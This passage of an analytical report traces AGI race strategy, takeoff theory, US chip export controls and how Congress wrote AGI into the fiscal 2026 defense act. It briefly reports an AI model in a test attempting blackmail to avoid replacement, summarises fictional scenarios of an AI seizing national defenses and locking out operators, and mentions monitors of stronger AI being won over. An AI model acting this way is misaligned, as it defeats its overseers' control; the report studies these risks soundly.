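In February 2025, a month before the MAIM proposal, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treated decisive advantage as one of several dangers rather than the center of a strategy. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the balance of power, help for nonexperts building weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and general instability. Their main example of a wonder weapon was a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not reply in kind.

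The first two problems involve different ways for a state to get ahead. A wonder weapon favors the state that has it first, while a systemic shift favors the one that reorganizes its economy, armed forces and institutions around AI. Most military technologies have worked in the second way. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany made the best use of tanks in 1940, against a French army that had at least as many. Mitre and Predd treated a wonder weapon as a possibility that planners must take seriously, without assuming that AGI would arrive soon or produce one. A crash program to win a race for AGI might address the first problem on their list, but it would neglect the others and might make the fourth and fifth worse.

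Gladstone AI, the contractor that had warned the State Department about extinction in 2024, examined the practical problems of a national project in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The report presents the Commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" as background. This shows that people close to the debate connected the two documents, but not that the commissioners had borrowed from the essay. The report also traces the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to years of discussion in Silicon Valley.

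Gladstone judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that the research was too exposed to espionage and sabotage for the status quo to continue. It treated the vulnerability of an American project as a defect to correct. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw weak security but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In their theory of MAIM, each side's ability to disable the other's project keeps the peace, so if one country began to succeed in making its laboratories impenetrable, its rivals could become more likely to attack before it finished.

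### A military journal imagines the winner losing

On February 12, 2026, Marine Corps University Press published *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), a long article urging the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and to avert existential risks that the winner would still face. The article shows what the press was willing to put before officers, but it isn't evidence of Marine Corps policy.

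Its endnotes cite Bostrom, Aschenbrenner, a 2025 RAND study of AGI and the rise and fall of nations, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Zweibelson also wrote that Aschenbrenner had drawn heavily on Bostrom without citing him. He probably did, since their subjects match so closely, though much of the influence may have come through later writers such as Kokotajlo.

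Zweibelson changed several terms as he borrowed them. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence for AGI, and when he quoted Yudkowsky and Soares on "artificial superintelligence" he inserted "AGI" in brackets, so his definitions largely omit the transition from AGI to superintelligence. He did discuss that transition later, and thought it might take less than a year. In the main text, he used "singleton" to mean a superintelligent AI that takes over the running of a society. In Bostrom's work, as one of Zweibelson's notes correctly explains, the term means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a human government.

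Like Aschenbrenner, Zweibelson measured the margin of victory in months. He wrote that an American lead of three to six months might be too short if China had stolen enough information, while a lead of one or two years might give democracies time to develop the technology more carefully. He recommended export controls, secrecy and locating critical infrastructure in the United States. He also warned that just before a country succeeded, its enemies might be tempted to launch a nuclear first strike because it would be their last chance.

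His fictional scenarios fit uneasily with these recommendations, because reaching AGI before a rival saves nobody in either the first or the last. In the first, the United States reaches AGI before China and enjoys several years of extraordinary progress. The American system then persuades the country's leaders that only it can protect them, and takes control of the national defenses on May 27, 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese system responds, and the two destroy most advanced technology without directly harming anyone. In the last, 27 national leaders promise that people will retain authority over a new AI defense network, and a week later its operators are locked out. Zweibelson regarded losing to an authoritarian state and losing to the machine as separate dangers that a strategy had to address together, but his measures against rivals are much more concrete than his measures for controlling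 AI. To keep control, he relied mainly on proposals such as using weaker, trusted AI systems to watch stronger ones, and he admitted that a clever system might win over those watching it.

### When a lead would be decisive

Whether any of these strategies makes sense depends on how long the leader would have a capability that its rival lacks. The initial lead is only the starting point. If a rival can steal the leader's system, the effective lead is the time until the theft, provided the rival has enough chips to run what it stole. After that, both armed forces have to turn AI into usable weapons:

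exclusive period = effective lead + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

The numbers below are illustrations, in months.

| Situation | Effective lead | Leader's fielding time | Follower's fielding time | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year lead, no theft | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Same lead, theft after six months | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Same theft, slow military adoption by the leader | 6 | 18 | 9 | −3 |
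| Six-month lead, no theft, cyberweapon | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the third case, the follower gets the weapon first. Sullivan was worried about this when he warned that the country with the best models could still lose. The last case helps explain why Aschenbrenner, Mitre and Predd all emphasized cyberattacks. A leader could finish and use a cyberweapon long before it could build a fleet of drones, so even a short lead might matter.

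An exclusive period of a given length is worth more when takeoff is faster, as the earlier example of a six-month lead showed. The leader also has to use its advantage before the period ends, and it cannot dominate a nuclear power without disabling that power's nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner argued that, without far better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He thought the essential algorithmic ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. If he and Gladstone were right about security, spending more on the race before fixing it would partly benefit China. Their remedy, to secure the laboratories first, is consistent with this, but it makes the size of the lead depend on counterintelligence at least as much as on research.

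Ideas also spread without theft, through publications, people who change jobs and products that competitors can study. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that technologies such as electricity shifted the balance of power over decades, in favor of the countries that spread them most widely through their economies. On that view, training engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt AI would do more for American power than reaching AGI a few months early. Proponents of a race can reply that past technologies are a poor guide to AI because none of them could do research to improve itself. Both sides have a point, and we could test their views by seeing whether automated research shortens the time between the leader's advances and whether rivals then take longer to catch up.

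## Takeoff in export controls and industrial policy

In the 1950s, long before writers on AI had a theory of take-off, economists used the word for the point at which a poor country's growth begins to sustain itself. American officials now make a related argument about AI and computer chips, that a country with a lead can use it to get further ahead, but they usually call this a race or a new industrial revolution.

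### Rostow's take-off

The American economic historian Walt Rostow introduced the idea of economic take-off in a 1952 book. *Historical growth modelling*, a chapter on theories of development, quotes his original definition of it as an increase in "the volume and productivity of investment" that produces a sustained rise in income per person. He developed the idea in *The take-off into self-sustained growth* (1955), a paper for MIT's Center for International Studies, which the CIA helped to fund, and published a journal article on it in 1956. In the article, he wrote that a take-off required a rise in productive investment from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent, at least one fast-growing manufacturing industry, and institutions able to exploit the expansion.

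Rostow (1960) argued in *The Stages of Economic Growth* that every society passes through five stages. The third is take-off, which he described as the interval when a country finally overcomes "the old blocks and resistances to steady growth". He dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783 and wrote that India and China had begun theirs in the 1950s.

Simple arithmetic shows why he put the threshold where he did:

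growth of output = share of income invested × yearly output per unit of capital

Suppose each dollar of new capital adds 30 cents a year to output, which is close to what Rostow assumed. A country that invests 5 percent of its income then grows by 1.5 percent a year, and if its population also grows by 1.5 percent, income per person stays the same. If the country invests 10 percent instead, output grows by 3 percent a year and income per person doubles in about 47 years.

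The economist Simon Kuznets doubted that this had happened. Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, complained that Rostow had never explained how modern growth differs from traditional growth. According to Rostow's *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990*, Kuznets had also argued that no clear line separates the take-off from the stage before it, and that the data did not show a large rise in investment during the take-off. Rostow added that Kuznets moved closer to his position in 1971 by dating the start of modern growth in eight countries to about the times Rostow had chosen. But a country's growth can have a datable start without investment doubling in 20 years. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later estimated that British investment took some 70 years to double as a share of output, from about 6 percent in 1760 to about 12 percent in 1831.

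Rostow called his 1960 book "A Non-Communist Manifesto". He joined the White House in 1961 as deputy national security adviser and was President Johnson's national security adviser from April 1966 to January 1969, during the Vietnam War. The encyclopedia entry *take-off point* credits his scheme with indirectly influencing and justifying American aid to poor countries. A senior American security official was therefore thinking in terms of "take-off" decades before Bostrom wrote about it.

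A link between Rostow's term and the AI sense is possible but undocumented. In *Better word than "singularity"*, a 2008 blog post, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton recommended "the Takeoff" as a replacement for Vinge's term and noted that people already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He explained the metaphor as leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration, and did not mention Rostow. Both uses could easily have come from aircraft. They also describe different kinds of growth, since Rostow's economy grows at a fairly steady rate after takeoff, while a self-improving AI improves faster and faster.

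### From steady growth to explosive growth

Economic models of AI combined the two meanings. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, argues that the Industrial Revolution's "growth takeoff" plausibly came from technologies that let economies substitute other inputs for land, which had always limited production. AI might similarly remove the limit that labor imposes.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the mechanism. In an ordinary economy, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. If AI and robots can do all the work, new machines bring their own labor, and doubling the machines doubles output. Let s be the share of output that people reinvest and A the yearly output per unit of capital. Ignoring wear and tear,

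growth rate = s × A

This is the same equation as Rostow's. His take-off came from raising s, which can never exceed 100 percent. In the AI models, A also rises, and it has no such ceiling. If s is 20 percent and A is 0.3, the economy grows by 6 percent a year. If AI systems take over research and their discoveries double A, growth rises to 12 percent, and another doubling makes it 24 percent. Each round of growth also funds more machines to do research, so the next doubling of A may come sooner, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort.

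RAND calls the fully automated case "Agent World" and treats its results as an upper bound because it assumes that people have already made such systems safe, which excludes loss of control from the model.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection to the economics. In a 2019 chapter, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose a research project consists of tasks that have to follow one another, and AI does a share f of the work m times as fast as people:

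speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

If AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project runs only about 9 times as fast, and it can't exceed 10 times however fast the AI gets. If AI does 99 percent, the speedup is about 50. The objection is strong as long as something essential still needs a person or a slow experiment, and it weakens as AI takes over the last tasks. It also overstates the limit if researchers can redesign projects to need fewer slow steps. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu named regulation as another factor that could slow growth. They still gave even odds that, by the end of the century, AI would make the world economy grow at about ten times its current rate.

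The two literatures now overlap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the chapter by Aghion and his colleagues alongside a forecast of AI takeoff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls its set of 12 economic indicators the "Takeoff Tracker". Two of them show strong evidence of takeoff: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Both were already rising before recent AI. Three others show mild evidence, and the remaining seven, including output and productivity growth, look normal.

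These indicators might miss a takeoff in the AI sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a feedback loop in AI research could run inside laboratories before much of the economy used the results. Yudkowsky expects no economic warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his prediction that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

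### As large a lead as possible

American chip controls began with the simpler idea of a growing lead. On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference that the government had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended such a lead in chips the year before. Sullivan said a lead of that size was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

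Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. It explained that China could use such chips to improve military planning and autonomous weapons, design weapons of mass destruction, and monitor its own citizens. The department intended the United States to hold the advantage, and it did not suggest that AI might improve itself.

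The controls could still produce a compounding lead. Suppose chip performance doubles every two years. If a rival may always buy chips two generations old, the best American chips stay four times as good as the rival's. If the rival is stuck at the level of 2022, the ratio is

ratio = 2^(t/2), with t in years since 2022

The American chips are then 4 times as good as the rival's in 2026 and 16 times as good in 2030. If the rival doubles its chips' performance every four years, the ratio in 2030 is only 4. Sullivan's argument thus depends on ordinary progress in chips and on how well China can make its own, and it would hold even if AI never contributed to its own development.

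### Amodei adds the feedback loop

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, connected the chip controls to AI that builds AI. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the good that "powerful AI" could do. He preferred that term to AGI and used it for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies. He expected them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He rejected the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions take time.

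In a section on peace and governance, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition, secure their supply chains and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. He called this the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. The proposal depends on AI speeding up science about tenfold, but not on an overnight takeoff. Amodei intended a coalition of states, rather than a company or a machine, to hold the advantage.

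Amodei made the link explicit in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to show the controls had failed. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by concentrating on military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Amodei wrote that this temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

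The last step relies on recursive self-improvement in Good's loose sense, and Amodei offered it only as a possibility. In this step, chips determine who crosses the threshold first and how many automated researchers each side can run afterward. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would have roughly a tenth of the leader's automated workforce, so its feedback loop would run more slowly even after it matched the leader's techniques. This workforce gap is a stronger reason for controls than a head start alone, because theft can quickly erase a head start, as the earlier example of a six-month lead showed.

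Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive also matters to the argument. Building a domestic chip industry takes many years, so controls are most useful if the critical period comes before China has built one. If powerful AI were 20 years away, China would have time to replace the chips it could not buy, and the controls might even encourage it to hurry. His fear of China's industrial base, however, would justify controls even without a feedback loop, as long as AI became militarily important.

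### Feith and a widening gap in chips

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who had worked on President Trump's National Security Council staff, argued for export controls without relying on the loop. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June 11 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that an "AI industrial revolution" was under way and that computing power would probably decide the contest with China. He wrote that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He added that Huawei would probably make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

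The lead he described compounds as Sullivan's does, because American chips improve while controls keep China from obtaining the machines it would need to match them. He mentioned that more chips let a developer run more experiments, but he did not claim that AI would take over the research, so his argument requires only ordinary competition. He worried about states using AI for assassination, surveillance and other exercises of power, and to show the stakes he cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

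Feith complained most sharply that the government was not enforcing its own policy. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. Taking those chips away would have increased the American advantage in computing power by half. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries through the cloud. The Trump administration had blocked and then allowed sales of the H20 chip, and in December 2025 it approved sales of the more capable H200. No H200s had reached China by April 2026.

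He denied that controls merely push China to make its own chips. He argued that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls to provoke it. This is a fair reply, but the same examples show that China can master difficult manufacturing when its government makes it a priority. His argument depends more on whether China can do the same with chips than on anything about AI.

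### Mahmood and a lead that does not grow

On April 16, 2026, Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), described China as a "fast-following adversary" about seven months behind. It focused on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one. Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges of this kind, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

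Mahmood cited sources from the debate over superintelligence. He praised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for predicting the importance of security, relied on Gladstone AI for a claim that states regularly steal leading models, and quoted the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. He borrowed the warnings about espionage but not the idea of an intelligence explosion. He also applied the Manhattan Project idea to China, arguing that it might nationalize its AI industry to pool its scarce chips and researchers, while American AI does well under private competition.

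Mahmood's evidence is hard to reconcile with a compounding lead. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all Chinese organizations together owned a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. Yet Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind since 2023. If computing power alone determined the gap, the gap should have widened. Mahmood attributed the steady lag to copying, because a copier advances whenever the original does, and he thought independent innovation was very unlikely to produce the same pattern. But published research, engineers who change jobs and smuggled chips could also keep a follower at a steady distance, and he conceded that the effect of distillation was hard to estimate.

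A steady lag would still become more dangerous in a fast takeoff, but Mahmood did not argue this. His recommendations, such as a task force against distillation and security standards for AI laboratories, make sense in an ordinary rivalry.

### Race, dominance and revolution

President Trump's main policy documents of the same period share this emphasis on rivalry.

| Document | Race and dominance | Industrial revolution | AGI and superintelligence | Takeoff |
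|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Both | Yes | Neither | No |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Both | No, the Manhattan Project instead | Neither | No |
| White House economists' paper, January 2026 | Both | Yes | Defines both, then sets AGI aside | No |

The AI Action Plan, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. The plan also calls for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, which is a narrower concern than a machine escaping human control.

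"Dominance" in this sense can support opposite policies on chips. The plan aimed to deny adversaries advanced computing power, which protects a lead, and to have the rest of the world build on American technology. An official who defines dominance as market share can conclude from the second goal that selling chips to China is a way to win. Feith objected to this reasoning because Chinese companies could use the chips to train better models and sell them elsewhere. Someone who believes in Amodei's feedback loop would object more strongly, since no revenue from chip sales would make up for losing a durable advantage.

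Trump's order of November 24, 2025, launched the Genesis Mission. It cites the Action Plan, describes "a race for global technology dominance", and compares the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data, supercomputers, and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, and semiconductors.

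The Genesis Mission is the closest thing in these documents to the growth models, because it is a government program to automate research. But the order does not mention that better AI might design better chips, which would then run better AI. Its stated aims are scientific discovery, national security, cheaper energy and a higher return on public research spending, and the agents work on problems that officials choose.

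### The White House economists and a second Great Divergence

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) came closest to takeoff in the AI sense. The title refers to the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asked whether AI would cause a second divergence. It defined AGI as a hypothetical AI able to perform all human intellectual tasks and superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. It took both definitions from a Google Cloud web page, as JASON had taken its definition of AGI from Wikipedia.

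The council also cited a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate over takeoff, and wrote that growth would be "absolutely explosive" if AI could do every human task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites the same paper for the same point. The citation is a documented link between the takeoff literature and the White House, though Hanson is an economist who rejected the idea of a single runaway project. The council then said AGI was outside the scope of its analysis, which covered only the specialized AI of the day.

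Hanson's number nevertheless appears in the council's table of forecasts, where it is easy to misread because the other entries are total effects on the level of output. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, for example, is 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, and a high estimate is 20 to 45 percent. Hanson's entry is at least 45 percent a year, a difference mentioned in a note below the table. Growth of 45 percent a year for a decade would make the economy about 41 times as large, far more than any other forecast in the table.

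The council suggested that the lowest forecasts were already wrong, because AI-related investment had raised output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But the council's footnote explains that this figure measures spending on data centers and equipment. Forecasts such as Acemoglu's concern how much AI will add to productivity, which may not be clear until after the data centers are built.

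An official who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution is also describing a change that took generations, however dramatic the comparison may sound. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in an International Monetary Fund magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argued from the history of steam, electricity and computers that AI's full economic effect would take time and depend on organization and policy. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts looked for periods that would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's measure, extended to doublings of any length. It found candidates only before 3000 BC, which rules out the Industrial Revolution.

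The council's figures are also relevant to whether a lead in AI builds on itself. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to data that covered only a fraction of large computing clusters. Yet a Microsoft report that the council quoted put the best American models only 11 months ahead of Israel's, which were the furthest behind among the seven countries with a model in the top 200.

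## How Congress wrote artificial general intelligence into defense law

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, directs senior defense officials to plan for AGI but does not define it. Congress passes this act every year to set policy for the Pentagon, and members attach many other proposals to it because it is one of the few bills that reliably pass. The White House economists, by contrast, defined AGI in January 2026 but left it out of their analysis.

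Earlier in 2025, House members had discussed AGI at a hearing and a senator had defined it in a bill. Hearing speeches and unpassed bills are not legally binding, so it matters which parts of the discussion became law.

### The hearing of June 25, 2025

At the hearing transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about why American AI should lead the world. Chairman John Moolenaar called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and spoke of a new Cold War, but he did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). Five of the 16 members present raised AGI, superintelligence or AI that does its own research, though they had different things in mind.

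Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a battle scene from *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that its rogue machines were a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention", so a highly capable system that waits for instructions would not qualify. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. But machines that had escaped human control would be outside the Chinese Communist Party's control too. Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

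Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and had co-founded Gladstone AI, which warned about extinction. He told the committee that the United States was in two separate races. One was with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was toward artificial superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and he thought the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

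Ritchie Torres used Beall's term in describing a race between countries. He compared the contest with China to the wartime race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had created the most advanced AI, but that it did apply to the need to keep the necessary energy and computing power in the United States. Clark spoke of "powerful AI" and of a country of geniuses in a data center, both phrases from his colleague Amodei's 2024 essay. He expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027.

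Nathaniel Moran described recursive self-improvement at the hearing, though nobody used the term. He understood that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this while preventing China from doing the same. Clark replied by describing a test in which Anthropic made its Claude Opus 4 model an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that an executive who was having an affair was about to replace it, and in some versions of the test it tried to blackmail him. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally does this.

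Moran also asked which line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AGI-level system could "take control of its own destiny and build itself and build its successors". This is Good's idea, and the danger it describes could arise in any country's laboratory, including an American one. Moran agreed that the line was critical, then returned to the need to win the race.

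Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether an independent AGI might then emerge that every country would have to deal with. The space-race comparison leaves out this possibility. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

The third witness, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, did not use the term AGI. When Neal Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world", Mahnken named too little regulation and too much. He worried most that Chinese commanders might trust an AI system's plan and start a war they could not win, which could happen with an ordinary system.

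### Toner's narrower subject

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had been more careful about terms in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee that spring. In the text published by CSET, the Georgetown University research center where she worked, she limited her remarks to "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, which she noted are only one part of a larger field. She defined AGI as AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, and superintelligence as AI far smarter and more capable than humans.

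Toner presented both as goals of particular companies. Her footnotes quoted the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected AGI within about two to five years, though she allowed that they might be too optimistic. She concluded that the government should help protect these companies' secrets from theft and should know what they are building. Speakers at the June hearing often switched between "AI" and "AGI" within a few sentences, which makes it hard to tell whether a claim about China's progress concerns surveillance cameras, chatbots or superhuman machines. Legislators can use Toner's distinction to ask which of these a proposal covers.

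### From S. 2604 to Section 1535

On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Rounds was one of the four senators whose 2024 roadmap had asked congressional committees for a better definition of AGI. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The bill may be connected to the June hearing in the House, but no connection is documented.

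The link between the bill and the defense act is much firmer. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), an entry in a legislative database, lists the Senate's defense bill as a companion to Rounds's. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a definition of AGI from an earlier version of the defense act that matches Rounds's word for word. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the Senate passed its version on October 9 by 77 votes to 20. The leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a common text without a formal conference and released it on December 8. That text used a new name for the committee proposed in Rounds's bill and did not include the definition of AGI.

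The enacted text, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, otherwise follows the bill closely.

| Clause | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks | None |
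| Members | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs, the services' deputy chiefs, four under secretaries, the chief AI officer and others | The same |
| Main policy duty | A strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways to pay for it | A policy on adopting and limiting the risks of systems beyond any that exist, including AGI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus a study of commanders' oversight and people's ability to override AI |
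| Adversaries | Their path toward the goal of AGI, and ways to counter AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and ways to counter AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report to Congress | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

Rounds's bill was mainly about acquiring AGI. It proposed purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees, similar to the long-term contracts that the U.S.-China Commission had recommended in 2024, and rested on the assumption that America's adversaries were also pursuing AGI. Section 1535 drops the financing and leaves open whether any adversary is pursuing AGI. It also adds duties that Rounds had not listed, concerning risk and whether people can override a system. The concern with losing control is therefore stronger in the law than in the bill, though it is about commanders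 losing control of their equipment rather than humanity losing control of its future.

Neither text mentions superintelligence or self-improvement. Both list the same technologies that might lead to AGI, such as AI agents, "world models" and computer chips modeled on the brain, but neither suggests that AI might do the development work itself. The named members do not include the under secretary for policy, whose office handles strategy and arms control, although the secretary of defense may add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

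Even so, the act marks a clear change in official attitudes since 2017, when JASON advised the Pentagon to spend little on AGI. Some outside groups welcomed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists Section 1535 among its policy wins. This shows that organized advocates wanted the committee, but not that they wrote the text.

### A legal term without a definition

Section 1535 uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) four times but does not define it. It does define "innovation ecosystem" and "artificial intelligence", borrowing the latter definition from the defense act for fiscal 2019. Journalists had to find their own definitions of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's description of AGI as able to match or exceed people at any task. Kraus explained it as AI that could automate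 most of the work that now requires human thinking.

The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a system that beats people at 60 of 100 representative cognitive tasks. China would have AGI under Rounds's definition, because the system beats people at most of the tasks, but not under IBM's, even if the system beat them at 99. The Pentagon could therefore report that an adversary has achieved AGI or that it is still far from doing so, and either statement would be consistent with the law. If officials changed their definition from one year to the next, Congress would also find it hard to compare their reports.

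The missing definition does less harm to the committee's main policy duty, which covers any system more advanced than those that exist. That duty mentions AGI only as an example, so officials can start planning without deciding what counts as AGI. This may be why the negotiators could do without a definition once they had broadened the committee's subject, though the text doesn't include their reasons. The definition in Rounds's version had a weakness in the word "potential", since people can argue about what a system might do with better training or more computing power. By late 2026, someone could reasonably have argued that existing models already met that definition.

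No company's legal duties depend on the term either. Section 1535 is an order to study and report, so a vague term causes far fewer problems there than it would in a prohibition. If the section banned AGI or required a license for it, a developer could not know whether it was breaking the law, and a court would eventually have to decide what the term meant. Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act would have had this problem because it would have imposed requirements on AGI itself.

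### The committee's deadline passes

The secretary of defense had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported that as of June 30 no public material showed whether he had done so or whether the committee had met. They noted that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that neither had happened.

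They had better reasons to doubt that the committee would achieve much. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It meets once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon and could pass the work to subordinates with less authority. But the committee is due to continue for 11 months after the report, which leaves time to act on its findings if anyone in Congress keeps asking about them.

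The caution it requires is also hard to reconcile with the department's own policy. The officials who must write a policy on the risks of AGI work for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose January 2026 AI strategy held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". As Kraus pointed out, the strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI adoption.

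On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks sent Hegseth a letter listing subjects for the committee, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He asked whether AI might become so good at AI research that its abilities would grow very quickly, which he called "rapid capability amplification" or "recursive improvement", and whether this could give one side "an enduring AI lead". Section 1535 leaves out both this feedback loop and the lasting advantage. Axios (2026), reporting on the letter, wrote of "potential breakout moments", another loose term for takeoff.

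Banks also asked how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data center and how China might sabotage American AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* had discussed both problems a year earlier and may have influenced the letter, but Banks cited no source for them. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days. The committee could study all of this under its duty to forecast where AI is heading, but a senator's letter cannot require it to do so.

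### Harrigan's amendment and the fiscal 2027 act

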